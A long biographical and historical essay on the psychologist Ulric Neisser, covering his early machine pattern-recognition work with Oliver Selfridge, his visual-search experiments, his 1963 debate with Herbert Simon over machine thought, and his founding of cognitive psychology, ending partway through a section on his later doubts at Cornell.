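# Ulric Neisser: from machine pattern recognition to cognitive psychology and beyond

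## Student years and machine pattern recognition, to 1960

Ulric Neisser (1928–2012) was a German-born American psychologist who studied perception, memory and intelligence. His book *Cognitive Psychology* (1967) named the branch of psychology that investigates how people take in, store and use information. Before writing it, he spent several years as a consultant to a group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) that was trying to make computers read letters and Morse code, which was early work in artificial intelligence. He later became a critic of cognitive psychology and studied how people perceive and remember outside the laboratory.

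He held these posts after his doctorate and a year as an instructor at Harvard:

- Brandeis University, from 1957
- University of Pennsylvania, in the mid-1960s
- Cornell University, 1967 to 1983
- Emory University, 1983 to 1996
- Cornell University again, from 1996

Obituaries differ on some dates. *Prof. Emeritus Neisser Dies Of Parkinson's Disease at 83*, Simon's notice in Cornell's student newspaper, says he began teaching there in 1976. Neisser himself gave 1967 in a 1997 conversation, published after his death as *Interview with Ulric Neisser* (Szokolszky, 2013), and linked the move to having just finished his book. Simon also dates the family's arrival in America to 1931, as does *Ulric Neisser, PhD*, a tribute from FABBS, a federation of behavioral science societies. Emory University's *Ulric Neisser, cognitive psychology pioneer, dies* (2012) gives 1933, which is the better date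 because his father, the economist Hans Neisser, left Germany that year and the family landed in New York in September.

### Harvard, Swarthmore and the schools of psychology

Neisser earned his bachelor's degree at Harvard in 1950, having found psychology more interesting than physics. He told Szokolszky that psychology then still consisted of rival schools, and that a newcomer had to decide which one to join.

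Behaviorism dominated American psychology departments, and behaviorists studied observable stimuli and responses while avoiding explanations by inner mental processes. A behaviorist might chart how often a rat pressed a lever under different food-reward schedules, but would leave out what the rat expected to happen. Martin (2012), in *Ulric Neisser Is Dead at 83; Reshaped Study of the Mind*, notes that the purest version of the doctrine denied that the mind exists. Many psychologists treated it more as a rule of method than as a claim about minds, but the rule was enough to keep attention, imagery and thinking off the research agenda. George Miller, who had taught Neisser at Harvard, looked back on the 1950s in *The cognitive revolution* (Miller, 2003) and argued that psychology had to free itself from behaviorism before it could join linguistics and computer science in studying cognition.

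Neisser preferred Gestalt psychology, a minority school of German origin which held that people perceive organised wholes, not sums of separate sensations. The usual example is a melody, which listeners still recognise when it is played in another key and every note changes, so the tune cannot be a list of particular notes. Martin calls the school holistic and less rigorous than the cognitive psychology that came later, which seems a little unfair to the work Neisser did in it.

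Neisser went to Swarthmore College hoping to study with Wolfgang Köhler, a founder of Gestalt psychology, but worked mostly with Köhler's colleague Hans Wallach, taking a master's degree in 1952. In experiments that Wallach, D. N. O'Connell and Neisser published in 1953, viewers looked at the shadow of a wire figure on a screen. The shadow looked flat while the figure was still, but solid once it turned. When viewers were later shown the same still shadow again, it tended to look solid too. The light reaching the eye was the same as at the start, so the viewers' experience in between must have changed what they saw.

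### Information theory and the doctorate

The third and newest influence was information theory, which the engineer Claude Shannon set out in 1948. It measures a message by how many alternatives the message rules out. A choice among N equally likely items carries log₂ N bits, so a binary digit carries 1 bit, a decimal digit 3.3, a letter of the alphabet 4.7 and a word from a list of a thousand about 10.

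Miller used this measure to test whether human memory has a fixed capacity in bits, as a telephone line does. A person who can repeat seven decimal digits is holding about 23 bits. If bits were the limit, the same person should manage 23 binary digits but only two words. People actually hold about seven items of any kind, according to *George Armitage Miller* (Harvard Department of Psychology). Miller concluded that they recode what they receive into larger units, which he called "chunks", and that the limit applies to chunks. He needed this recoding step to explain the results, though behaviorists had no use for a step that nobody could observe. Psychologists came to call this kind of explanation information processing, which treats the mind as carrying out a series of operations on information, with the computer program as its model.

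Ira Hyman, a former student of Neisser's, writes in the Association for Psychological Science's collection of memoirs, *Remembering the Father of Cognitive Psychology*, that Neisser learned information theory from Miller at both Harvard and MIT. That fits an unsigned biographical sketch, *Ulric Neisser*, which says he moved to MIT after Swarthmore. Miller was working at MIT in those years. Neisser stayed only briefly before returning to Harvard for his doctorate.

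Neisser's 1956 dissertation was in psychophysics, the measurement of how sensation depends on the physical stimulus. Academic Tree's *Ulric Neisser*, part of a user-compiled genealogy of researchers, lists his adviser as S. S. Stevens, the leading figure in that field. The subject was the "quantal hypothesis", put forward by Stevens and two colleagues in 1941, that perceived loudness and pitch change in small fixed steps, each of size Q, rather than smoothly. A steady tone usually leaves some excitation over, between 0 and Q, which is too little to trigger the next step. Suppose that an increment Δ is added to the tone, and that the listener reports a change only when it produces two further steps. The chance of a report is then zero until Δ reaches Q, rises in a straight line as (Δ − Q)/Q, and reaches certainty at 2Q. The rival theory, that many small random influences blur the threshold,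 predicts an S-shaped curve. Telling a straight line from a shallow S takes careful procedure, and Neisser's dissertation was a study of the method.

### Lincoln Laboratory

Neisser's more important connection with MIT came through Oliver Selfridge, a friend he made while at Harvard. Selfridge was a mathematician at Lincoln Laboratory, MIT's centre for defence electronics, and Neisser worked in his group as a part-time consultant in the later 1950s. Burck (1964), in *Will the computer outwit man?*, a report for Fortune magazine, describes both men as "of M.I.T.", but Neisser was a visiting psychologist there, not a member of the faculty, and his job from 1957 was at Brandeis.

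The group worked on pattern recognition, the task of assigning a varied input, such as a handwritten letter, to the class it belongs to. Selfridge and Neisser described the group's results to a general audience in *Pattern Recognition by Machine*, published in the August 1960 issue of Scientific American. According to the magazine's summary line, computers can think but "still cannot perceive". Three years later, Neisser disputed that they can think. The programs of the day could play checkers and prove theorems in logic, but only after a person had picked out the relevant facts and typed them in. A child can pick out relevant facts long before learning to prove anything. Selfridge and Neisser suspected that mechanical problem-solving would remain a series of isolated feats until machines could also pick out the facts they needed.

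Part of the difficulty is that people cannot state the rules they use. They have a basis for sorting marks into As and not-As, but, according to a passage that Burck quotes, "it is too complex to be specified explicitly". People teach a pattern by pointing to examples, and the two men thought a machine would also have to learn from examples.

### Why templates fail

A computer in 1960 could store a letter as a grid of black and white squares, encoded as a string of ones and zeros. The obvious way to identify the letter was to compare its grid with an ideal grid, or template, for each letter of the alphabet and choose the template that matched on the most squares.

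Template matching fails when a letter changes position. If an A shifts two squares to the right, most of its black squares land on white ones, though any reader still recognizes it, just as a listener recognizes a melody in a new key. A program can correct for this by first moving, turning and rescaling the unknown letter into a standard position. Selfridge and Neisser thought this an improvement, partly because it split the work into two levels, one that tidies the image and another that compares it with the templates. But they did not think it was enough, because people print letters with gaps, curves for corners and every sort of slant. Even in perfect position, a badly made A may match the template for R on more squares than the template for A.

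They proposed to describe letters by features, meaning measurable properties that help to classify an input. An A tends to be narrower at the top than at the bottom and to open downwards, and it usually has two steep strokes and one flatter one. No single feature is enough to identify an A, since an H also has two steep strokes and a W also opens downwards in places, so identification depends on the balance of evidence from all the features.

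### One test at a time, or all at once

A program can use features in two ways. The article illustrates both with the letters A, H, V and Y and three tests, which check for a hollow at the top, a crossbar and a vertical line.

| Letter | Hollow at top | Crossbar | Vertical line |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | no | yes | no |
| H | yes | yes | yes |
| V | yes | no | no |
| Y | yes | no | yes |

A sequential program tests one feature at a time, and each result determines the next test. If there is no hollow at the top, the letter is an A and the program stops. If there is one, the program tests for a crossbar, which means the letter is an H. If there is no crossbar, it tests for a vertical line, which distinguishes a Y from a V. The method is quick and suits a computer, which carries out instructions one after another, but it cannot correct an early mistake. If someone prints an A whose two strokes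 don't quite meet, the program finds a hollow at the top, then a crossbar, and classifies the letter as an H without checking any other features.

A parallel program applies every test to every letter and sends all the results to a single decision unit. One wrong result then need not decide the outcome, because the others can outweigh it. Three tests give little protection, because V and Y differ only on the vertical line test, and an error there misidentifies the letter whether the tests run in parallel or in sequence. The protection grows as the tests multiply and overlap. Parallel tests also handle differences of degree better. An A may be very hollow underneath or almost flat, and a program that must choose yes or no before moving to the next test loses that difference.

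Selfridge devised the parallel scheme himself and presented it at a symposium in 1958 under the name Pandemonium. He described its parts as demons. Each feature demon looks for one property in the image. Above the feature demons, each letter has its own demon, which adds up the relevant reports, giving each a weight, and shouts in proportion to the total. A decision demon picks the loudest. The system learns by changing the weights after each right or wrong answer. Later writers have sometimes named Neisser as co-inventor, and Hyman writes in his memoir that Neisser worked on the model with Selfridge, but the original paper has one author. Neisser helped explain the idea and then brought it into psychology, beginning with his experiments on visual search at Brandeis.

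### The letter program

The article's main example was a program by Worthie Doyle, another member of the Lincoln group. It learned to recognise ten hand-printed letters (A, E, I, L, M, N, O, R, S and T) using 28 features that Doyle had chosen.

In the learning phase the program received samples together with their correct names, and kept a tally for each feature. One feature was the largest number of times that a horizontal line drawn across the letter would cut its strokes. In training, the answer "three" came up 72 times, and 6 of those letters were As. When an unknown letter later gave the answer "three", the program therefore credited A with

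6/72 = 0.083

which is the share of past "threes" that had turned out to be As. With ten letters to choose from, a feature that carried no information would give each of them about 0.1 if all were equally common, so three crossings count slightly against an A. The program found the corresponding figure for each of the other nine letters, went on to the next feature, and at the end added up what each letter had collected from all 28. In the worked example A finished with 4.579 and T with 3.823, and the program answered A.

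The totals can exceed 1 because each one adds up probabilities from 28 features. Each feature's probabilities for the ten letters sum to 1, so the ten totals sum to 28 and average 2.8. The score of 4.579 is well above that average, and T's score is fairly close behind.

Doyle's program adds the probabilities. A statistician who took the features to be independent would multiply them, and the choice can change the answer. Suppose that two features give one letter probabilities of 0.9 and 0, and another letter 0.4 and 0.4. The first letter scores higher by addition, 0.9 to 0.8, but lower by multiplication, 0 to 0.16, because a single zero makes the whole product zero. With a small training set, a zero may mean only that the right kind of sloppy A has not come up yet, so addition is the more forgiving rule. However, it also means that very strong evidence against a letter lowers its total only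 slightly. The sums are useful only for ranking the letters and are not themselves probabilities.

The program made about 10 per cent fewer correct identifications than human readers. People misread about 3 per cent of hand-printed characters when they see them one at a time, out of context. If that rate held for Doyle's ten letters, the program identified about 87 per cent correctly. This was a good result for 1960, though the program had only ten letters to tell apart.

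### Morse code, and three problems left over

The article's other example, MAUDE (Morse Automatic Decoder), dealt with a signal that has no clear breaks. A Lincoln group under Bernard Gold developed it to turn hand-sent Morse code into text. In ideal Morse, a dash lasts three times as long as a dot, and the silences within a character, between characters and between words last one, three and seven dots. Telegraphers time their signals so irregularly that some of their dots are longer than some of their dashes.

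MAUDE began with the silences. No character in its list had more than six marks, and six marks have only five silences between them, so any six silences in a row must include at least one that ends a character. The program took the longest of each six to end a character and the shortest to lie inside one. It used these labelled silences to work out a dividing line for the rest, then sorted dots from dashes by a similar method. If the result contained a group of marks that was not a Morse character, the program split the group at its longest silence and tried again. The dividing lines moved with the sender's speed, so a mark of the same length could be a dot early in a message and a dash later. MAUDE made only slightly more errors than a skilled operator.

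Selfridge and Neisser regarded three problems as unsolved. The first was segmentation, or cutting a continuous signal into the right pieces. MAUDE solved this for Morse by relying on a peculiarity of the code that speech lacks, since speakers seldom pause between words. Doyle's program avoided the problem by taking letters one at a time. Another unsolved problem was learning at several levels. Doyle's program learned how much each feature counted for each letter, but everything below that stage stayed as he had written it.

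Selfridge and Neisser were most concerned with where features come from. No program of the time could invent a new test. People had to devise the tests, such as counting how often a pattern crossed a horizontal line, and no amount of training could make up for a poor choice. Until someone removed this limit, they wrote, artificial intelligence would "remain tainted with artifice". Selfridge's Pandemonium paper had sketched a remedy, in which the system would discard feature demons that contributed little and make new ones by altering or combining the useful ones, but this was more a proposal than a working method.

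Some researchers hoped that a network of many simple units, connected at random and rewarded for correct answers, would develop features on its own. Selfridge and Neisser did not believe that such a network could develop features of any sophistication. The best-known machine of this kind was the Perceptron of Frank Rosenblatt, a Cornell psychologist, in which random wiring connected light sensors to a layer of "association" units. Burck reported in 1964 that it could improve its recognition of numbers and letters with practice, but judged that hand-written programs had so far been more productive. The Perceptron's design supported Selfridge and Neisser's doubts. Training changed only the connections leading out of the association units, so the machine learned how much weight to give each feature. It could not learn new features, because the random wiring that determined what each association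 unit responded to stayed fixed.

### How the judgment fared

Their diagnosis has held up better than their forecast. Feature generation was the bottleneck, and recognition programs depended on hand-made features for decades. But networks eventually learned features from data, and reading hand-printed letters is no longer a serious test of a machine. The neocognitron, which Kunihiko Fukushima proposed in Japan in 1979, formed its own feature detectors from unlabelled examples and read handwritten characters. In 1989 Yann LeCun and colleagues at Bell Laboratories trained a network on handwritten digits from American postal codes. All its connection strengths started at random values, and training adjusted every layer, including those that detect strokes and corners. It misread about 5 per cent of digits it had not been trained on. In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton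 applied the same approach to more than a million photographs and easily beat systems whose features people had designed.

The sceptics were still partly right. These networks were random only in their starting strengths. Their designers had fixed the layout, so that each unit received input from a small patch of the image and the same detector applied everywhere, and had supplied a rule for passing corrections back through the layers. Nobody in 1960 had such a rule for a network of several layers. The objection was sound for random wiring with simple reward, but wrong about what networks could become.

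Neisser himself was partly won over by network models. In 1988 he invited Hinton to Emory for a week-long workshop on them. William Brewer, a psychologist who attended, recalls in the Association for Psychological Science memoirs that Neisser admired how naturally the networks satisfied many constraints at once, but wondered why such deep ideas did not make him want to run a new experiment. In 1997 he told Szokolszky that recognising an object, such as one's own car in a car park, draws on a mix of unreliable clues and expectations, and that "some sort of PDP neural net" handles it very well. PDP, for parallel distributed processing, was the usual name in the 1980s for networks of many simple units working together, a description that would also fit Pandemonium.

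## Brandeis and the 1963 argument about machine thought

Neisser went to Brandeis, a young university outside Boston, in 1957. Abraham Maslow headed its psychology department. He was known for ranking human needs from food and safety up to "self-actualization", the wish to become all that one can be. Maslow found behaviorism too mechanical and Freud's psychoanalysis too gloomy, and he was a leader of humanistic psychology, which he offered as a "third force" beside them.

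Neisser shared Maslow's idealism, and both men admired the Gestalt psychologists, but Neisser remained an experimenter. In *The Cognitive Revolution in Psychology*, Bernard Baars (1986) judges that humanistic psychology had almost no influence on scientific psychology in America, and that the little it had was very indirect, with Neisser as an example. Neisser may have taken one idea from Maslow more directly. Maslow wrote in 1943 that most behavior has several motives at once, so that a person may eat partly from hunger and partly for comfort. Twenty years later, Neisser made a similar claim as one of his objections to machine thought, although he could also have taken it from Freud, who held a similar view.

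### Searching for ten letters at once

At Brandeis, Neisser tried to find out whether people test features one at a time or all at once, as the two kinds of program in the 1960 article did. He gave volunteers a column of 50 short lines of jumbled letters and asked them to look down it for a target, such as a K, that could be on any line. A clock started when the column appeared and stopped when the volunteer turned a switch.

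The total time includes getting started and working the switch, so Neisser plotted it against the position of the target and used the slope of the graph to measure the search time per line. Suppose that a K on line 10 takes 2 seconds to find and a K on line 40 takes 5 seconds. The 30 extra lines take 3 seconds, or 0.1 second each. At that rate the first 10 lines take 1 second, and the other second is not spent searching. Practised searchers reached roughly this speed with six letters to a line, which is less than 20 milliseconds a letter. Most people take about ten times as long as that to press a button when a light comes on.

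Searchers found a Z faster among round letters such as O and Q than among angular ones such as V and X. This fits the idea that they were checking for slanting strokes and corners better than the idea that they were comparing each letter with a stored picture of a Z. They took much longer to find the one line without a Q than the one line with a Q, because finding the line without one meant spotting a Q on every other line they checked. Many said that the letters they passed over were a blur. Neisser concluded that they had rejected most letters from a few features, without identifying them.

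In 1963 Neisser, R. Novick and R. Lazar reported an experiment in which volunteers searched lists for one letter or numeral, for any of five, or for any of ten. If a searcher compares each letter with each target in turn, a line of six letters needs 6 comparisons for one target and 60 for ten. At a fixed time per comparison, a line that took 0.1 second with one target would take 1 second with ten. Beginners were slower with more targets, but after some weeks of practice the volunteers searched for ten about as fast as for one. Neisser noted that people who read newspapers for clipping agencies similarly scan for the names of hundreds of clients at once, though they need long training.

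He took the result as evidence for parallel processing of the kind in Pandemonium. The result rules out comparing every letter with every target in turn, but not every sequential method, because a well-arranged series of tests can eliminate many targets with one answer. The sequential program in the 1960 article did this when it sorted A from H, V and Y.

The errors are a more serious difficulty. Fast searchers missed a fair number of targets, and a searcher who accepts more misses can keep up speed. Neisser's group averaged the misses over all the targets, which can hide a change in the misses for any one of them. Suppose someone searching for four letters one at a time misses 5 per cent of each of three easy letters and 25 per cent of a hard one, an average of 10 per cent. If the same person, searching for all four together, misses 2 per cent of each easy letter and 34 per cent of the hard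 one, the average is still 10 per cent. When experimenters in the 1970s counted errors letter by letter, they found that some practised searchers kept their speed but missed the hardest letter more often when they were also looking for others. In one experiment, one of the three searchers never got as fast with four targets as with one. The experimenters concluded that neither a sequential model nor a strictly parallel one fitted.

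Walter Schneider and Richard Shiffrin found in 1977 that practice nearly removed the delay caused by extra targets, but only if the same characters were always targets. When a target on one trial could be a background character on the next, each extra target still slowed the search after thousands of trials. Neisser's searchers had probably acquired a specialised skill with a fixed set of letters, so his finding holds better for that skill than for visual search in general.

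### Several trains of thought

Neisser applied the same distinction to thinking in "The Multiplicity of Thought", published in the British Journal of Psychology in 1963. He proposed that several more or less independent trains of thought usually run at the same time. A person is aware of only one, the "main sequence", which deals with its material step by step. The others may or may not influence it. He thought they stay outside awareness because consciousness can follow only one train at a time. This would explain how the answer to a problem can come to someone who has turned to other things.

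Psych Web's *Two Modes of Thought* quotes a 1963 article by Neisser, almost certainly this one. In it, he says that many writers had already divided mental processes into an orderly, controllable kind and a kind that is harder to describe. He thought it was no coincidence that programmers faced the same choice between sequential and parallel designs. *Two Modes of Thought* matches his two kinds with the psychologist Jerome Bruner's "analytic" and "intuitive" thinking, and with the slow and fast systems in Daniel Kahneman's *Thinking, Fast and Slow* (2011).

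Kahneman's division matches Neisser's only loosely. Kahneman's concerns speed and effort, while Neisser's concerns how many operations go on at once, and a fast process can still be sequential. The brain injuries that Psych Web offers as support are also a loose match. One patient, with damage near the amygdala, remembered that a loud horn came before each electric shock but showed no bodily fear of the horn. Another, with damage to the hippocampus, reacted to the horn but could not recall the connection. These cases separate knowing a fact from responding to it emotionally, but they do not show whether either process runs in parallel. Neisser's own search experiments give only limited support, since a person who can test for ten letter shapes at once may not be able to pursue two lines of reasoning at once.

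### "The Imitation of Man by Machine"

Neisser's best-known argument about computers appeared in Science on 18 January 1963. He began by observing that hardly anyone a generation earlier had believed a machine could think as a person does, while many people now expected to see it in their lifetimes. Neisser considered the new confidence nearly as naive as the old doubt, which had come from not understanding what machines could do. He argued that people who expected machines to think like humans did not understand what thinking is.

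Herbert Simon, a social scientist at the Carnegie Institute of Technology and one of the founders of artificial intelligence, was the most prominent believer in machine thought. In 1957 he had announced that machines could already think, learn and create, and that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion. In *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, Dreyfus (1965) compared such forecasts with what programs had achieved. The Logic Theorist, a program Simon wrote with Allen Newell and J. C. Shaw, had proved 38 of 52 theorems from a standard work of logic, but their chess program had lost to a ten-year-old novice in 35 moves.

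The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus thought that digital computers would fail at whole classes of task. Neisser instead asked whether a machine that succeeds at a task does it the way a person would. Another result in Dreyfus shows that a machine can succeed without working as a person does. A program by the logician Hao Wang proved all 52 theorems in less than five minutes, without the rules of thumb that Newell, Shaw and Simon had put into their program to make it search as people do. Wang's program was more successful, but psychologists could learn less from it about human reasoning.

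Neisser named three "fundamental and interrelated" features of human thought that were missing from every program then existing or planned. Simon (1967), in *Motivational and Emotional Controls of Cognition*, quotes them in full:

1. Human thinking takes place within a cumulative process of growth and adds to it.
2. It begins in close association with emotions and feelings, and never entirely loses that association.
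3. Almost all human activity, thinking included, serves many motives at the same time.

Neisser's first point can be defended even though a few programs of the time did learn. Arthur Samuel's checkers program stored past positions and adjusted how it evaluated new ones, and Burck reported in 1964 that it consistently beat Samuel. But it learned only how to win at checkers. A child who learns to play also learns how to lose to a friend and how long an adult will keep playing, and brings all this to whatever they learn next. Growth in this sense changes what a person wants as well as what they can do, which is why Neisser could call the three features interrelated.

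Hong (2004) quotes Neisser's conclusion in *Man and Machine in the 1960s*, a history of the decade's fears about technology. If machines really thought as humans do, Neisser wrote, people would have "no more reason to fear them than to fear men". But he objected that a computer's intelligence "does not grow, has no emotional basis, and is shallowly motivated". He thought this did not matter in technical work, where it is fairly simple to say what counts as a solution, but mattered a great deal if people used computers to make social decisions, because the standards for a good answer there are as subtle and as mixed in motive as human thinking.

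Neisser worried that a capable machine would apply too narrow a standard. He did not argue that computers were useless or would stay stupid. Burck discussed a similar fear, that people would hand moral and social decisions to computers. He reasoned that this fear would no longer matter if machines ever surpassed human brainpower, since their judgments would then be better too. Neisser's argument gives a reason to doubt that conclusion, because a machine may be far better than any person at reaching the goal its users gave it, and that goal may still be a poor statement of what they want. Hong reads the passage as part of a wider shift in the 1960s, when writers who could no longer treat reasoning as what made humans distinctive turned to feeling. That is true of the period, but it fits only one of Neisser's three points.

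### Simon's reply

Simon gave an early version of his answer to Neisser in a lecture at Harvard in March 1963, two months after Neisser's article, and published the full paper in 1967. He called Neisser's views "perceptive and informed" and conceded that development played a small part in existing programs, that emotion played almost none, and that most programs seemed to pursue a single goal. He set out to answer the objections about emotion and multiple goals, and left development to another paper. He also said that his subject was human behavior, not what computers can do.

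He started from the assumption that the nervous system works mainly in series, which is hard to reconcile with "The Multiplicity of Thought". He estimated that its processes affect only about seven of Miller's chunks in a tenth of a second. He also argued that parts working in parallel must keep in step if they depend on each other, and that whatever keeps them in step will itself work in series. This argument suits his example of patting one's head while rubbing one's stomach, but it is weaker against trains of thought that, as Neisser described them, hardly depend on each other.

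A serial system can organise its work as a hierarchy of routines. To walk to the 1400 block, it repeats "walk a block" and "cross an intersection" until it arrives, and "walk a block" is itself a repetition of steps. Such programs look single-minded because every step serves the goal at the top. Simon added four devices to loosen this arrangement.

A routine needs rules for when to stop pursuing a goal. A chess routine may stop because it has found checkmate, or because it has found a move that is good enough, such as one that wins at least a pawn. Simon called the second case "satisficing". The routine may also run out of time and take the best move so far, which he called impatience, or stop after all its methods have failed, which he called discouragement.

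A new goal can wait in a queue until the present one is finished. This works if all the goals together need only a small part of the time available, and if each arises early enough. Hunger, for instance, has to begin early enough to leave time to find food before starvation. The system can set aside a fixed period for needs that recur regularly, such as sleep.

When a goal involves several conditions, Simon saw no need to single out one of them as the real goal. A gentleman who wants dinner, for example, wants it cooked, legally obtained and eaten with a knife and fork, perhaps in a dinner jacket. A program can test each possible action against all the conditions, and chess programs already weighed the safety of their pieces against control of the centre.

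Queues fail when something cannot wait, so the system also needs an interruption process that monitors for anything urgent while other work goes on and can set that work aside. Simon listed three triggers: sudden events such as a loud noise, bodily needs that pass a threshold, and memories that arouse anxiety. He identified this mechanism with much of what people call emotion. For example, a sudden noise replaces the current goals with new ones, the body becomes aroused, and the person feels fear.

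The theory explains some familiar facts. A novice cyclist keeps breaking off a conversation to attend to the road, but with practice he stops doing so and becomes less agitated. Other people arouse strong emotion because they are the least predictable part of anyone's surroundings, and a salesman finds customers less stressful as he learns to predict them. Aaron Sloman and Monica Croucher developed a similar idea in 1981, when they argued that any robot with many motives and limited time would need mechanisms of this kind and so would have emotions.

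Simon's reply to Neisser is strongest on motives. A queue does not help much, because it serves motives one after another and Neisser had said "at the same time". Testing one action against several criteria does meet that condition. Simon's chess example is weak, because protecting pieces and controlling the centre are both ways of winning. His example of a speaker who wants to inform, please and impress his listeners is the sort of case Neisser meant. Simon blamed the single-mindedness of existing programs on the limited criteria programmers had given them, and said that the basic mechanisms already existed. He was probably right about this, although he had no program that behaved like the speaker.

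Simon's reply on emotion addressed a narrower claim than Neisser's. In Simon's theory, emotion mostly interrupts thinking from outside, whereas Neisser had said that thinking begins in emotion and never fully separates from it. A mathematician's fondness for a problem, for example, may keep her working on it for years without interrupting anything. Simon could reply that this fondness sets her goals, and his theory does allow motives to direct attention. But he calls this motivation, and says that a serial system can respond to many motives without a special mechanism for emotion. He largely set aside bodily arousal and the feelings themselves, and admitted in a footnote that the theory probably did not cover intense emotional responses to music. He had described one important function of emotion, not just imitated its outward signs, but he left much of the "intimate association" he had promised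 to explain unexplained.

Simon weakened both answers by leaving out growth. The gentleman's criteria for dinner come from his upbringing, but in Simon's model a programmer would have to write them in. Simon did let experience change which events interrupt a person and how the person responds, so his system was not wholly static. But he did not explain how people acquire new motives, and if Neisser was right that the three features depend on each other, Simon could not leave that explanation for another paper.

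### The three differences in 2025 and 2026

Language models now do a great deal of intellectual work that no program could do in 1963, but Neisser's question about how they do it is still open. Growth remains the clearest difference. Developers usually fix a model's connection strengths after training, so what it picks up in use lasts only as long as the conversation or a store of saved notes. In 2025 Adam Zweiger, Jyothish Pari and colleagues at MIT tried to change this by having a model write its own training material and update itself from it, but it tended to lose earlier learning as the updates accumulated. Ala Tak and colleagues reported in 2025 that they had located activity inside language models that represents how a person would appraise a situation, for example as pleasant or as someone else's fault, and that altering this activity changed which emotion the model attributed to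 that person. This is evidence that models represent emotions and use the representations, but not that their thinking grew out of having emotions. Several motives are the easiest of the three to find a counterpart for, since developers commonly train one model to be correct, helpful and harmless. In 2025 DeepSeek, a Chinese laboratory, described using such a mixture of rewards for its R1 model. The method is close to Simon's goal with several criteria, and people still choose the criteria, whereas Neisser had in mind motives that a person acquires by growing up.

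## From Cognitive Psychology (1967) to Cognition and Reality (1976)

Neisser wrote most of *Cognitive Psychology* at the psychiatrist Martin Orne's research unit at the University of Pennsylvania. The book took him about two and a half years.

In *Cognitive Psychology* (1967), Neisser defined cognition as all the processes by which sensory input is "transformed, reduced, elaborated, stored, recovered, and used". He included images and hallucinations, which have no matching input. He admitted that every psychological event is cognitive on this definition, so he marked off the field by the kind of question its researchers ask. A woman asked why she left a party early may say that she wanted to sleep, which is about motives, or that her host seemed tired, which is about what she saw and believed. Cognitive psychology deals with answers of the second kind.

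Behaviorists would have rejected both answers, but Neisser spent little time on their objections. He wrote that a generation earlier he would have needed a chapter of self-defense. Now it was enough to say that psychologists should study cognitive processes "because they are there".

Neisser's main claim was that people construct what they perceive. The pattern of light that a page casts on the eye shifts several times a second as the eye moves, and it never much resembles the page, yet the reader sees one steady page. Neisser concluded that people have no direct access to the world and that the mind builds the world they experience from poor sensory information.

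### From a flash of letters to a memory

The book follows information inward from the senses. Neisser devoted about 150 pages to vision, about 100 to hearing, and fewer than 30 to memory and thought combined.

He started with an experiment George Sperling published in 1960. Sperling flashed three rows of four letters for a twentieth of a second, and viewers could report only four or five of the twelve. In another condition, a tone just after the flash signaled which row to report, and viewers then gave about three of its four letters. They did not know in advance which row to report, so about nine letters (three from each row) must still have been available when the tone sounded. The advantage faded within about a second. Neisser called this brief visual store "iconic memory" and its counterpart in hearing "echoic memory", and psychologists still use both names.

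Neisser drew on Selfridge's Pandemonium and his own search experiments to explain recognition, but he thought that feature detectors were not enough, because recognition also requires working out which strokes belong to which object. He proposed that "preattentive" processes first divide the whole field into rough objects, all at once, and that attention then builds up one object in detail. He explained listening similarly, proposing that a listener guesses what a speaker is saying, generates an internal version of it and checks that version against the sound. On this account, someone who follows one conversation at a party constructs only that conversation.

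His account of memory owed most to the Cambridge psychologist Frederic Bartlett. In 1932 Bartlett had described how English readers retold a Native American story, shortening it and turning unfamiliar details into familiar ones, so that canoes became boats. Neisser likewise argued that people keep traces of earlier acts of construction and build memories from those, much as a palaeontologist reconstructs a dinosaur from a few bones. He denied that they store a copy of an experience that later reappears unchanged. The theory explains people's mistakes well but has more trouble explaining why they are so often right, and Neisser later turned against his own framework because of this problem.

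### The program as an analogy

Neisser thought that psychologists had gained nothing from counting bits, as Miller and others had tried to do. People constantly decide which parts of a message matter, unlike a telephone line. He found computer programs more useful, because a program is a recipe for selecting, storing, combining and recovering information.

Neisser preferred "program analogy" to "computer analogy", since the same program can run on physically different machines. Someone trying to understand a computer's program does not much care whether the machine stores data in magnetic cores or thin films. For the same reason, Neisser left out most of the physiology of the brain. Some biochemists at the time suspected that RNA molecules carried memories. He replied that even if they were right, psychologists would still not know how people use their memories. He compared himself to an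 economist, who studies the flow of capital rather than the paper and gold. He separated psychology from physiology too strictly, and his own later theory of perception relied on evidence from brain damage.

The analogy with computer programs reassured Neisser that theories about mental structures could describe something real, which many psychologists had doubted. A program is only a flow of symbols, yet it controls real machinery. The analogy also gave him hypotheses. For example, programs often contain an executive routine, which decides what the other routines do. A theory in which people search their own memories seems to need a little person inside the head to do the searching, but an executive routine can do it instead.

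Neisser borrowed programmers' concepts one at a time and judged each by how well it fitted data from people. He did not go on to write programs to serve as theories, as Newell, Shaw and Simon had intended the Logic Theorist to do. His approach was consistent with his view in 1963 that no existing program thought as people do.

### "Father of cognitive psychology"

Most of the ideas in Neisser's *Cognitive Psychology* had precedents, as did its title, which Thomas Verner Moore had used for a book in 1939. Frank Kessel and William Bevan report in their chapter of *Points of View in the Modern History of Psychology* (Buxton, 1985) that Miller dated the birth of cognitive science to 11 September 1956. On that day, Newell and Simon presented the Logic Theorist at an MIT symposium and Noam Chomsky presented his formal models of language. In the same year, Jerome Bruner, Jacqueline Goodnow and George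 Austin described cognitive processes as the means by which organisms "achieve, retain, and transform information", which is close to Neisser's definition eleven years later. In England, Donald Broadbent published a full information-processing theory of attention in 1958, in which a filter passes one stream of input at a time to a channel of limited capacity.

Kessel and Bevan see two approaches in this early work. Miller, Newell and Simon wanted formal, detailed models, whereas Bruner used the language of information more loosely and was closer to Bartlett and social psychology. Neisser drew on both, and he put perception, attention, language and memory into one framework that a student could learn. Mind Hacks' *Ulric Neisser, psychology's repentant revolutionary* similarly credits him with being the first to combine the existing parts into a coherent whole.

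Neisser did not claim more than this. He told Szokolszky that readers wrote to thank him for naming what they were already doing, like the man in Molière's play who learns that he has been speaking prose all his life. According to a reader's comment on the Association for Psychological Science memoirs, he later called himself only the field's "godfather". That seems about right, although it may understate how much the book did to organise the field. David Rubin, a memory researcher at Duke University, recalls in the same memoirs that for decades he taught from textbooks that followed Neisser's outline chapter by chapter.

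### Doubts at Cornell

Neisser was uneasy with laboratory methods even before his 1967 book. Stoper, his graduate student at Brandeis, remembers that he distrusted experiments on people who sat in dark rooms with their heads clamped. After the book appeared, psychologists took up its information-processing half and produced one reaction-time study after another. Neisser told Szokolszky that he found these studies boring, stopped reading them and did not care which reaction times were faster.

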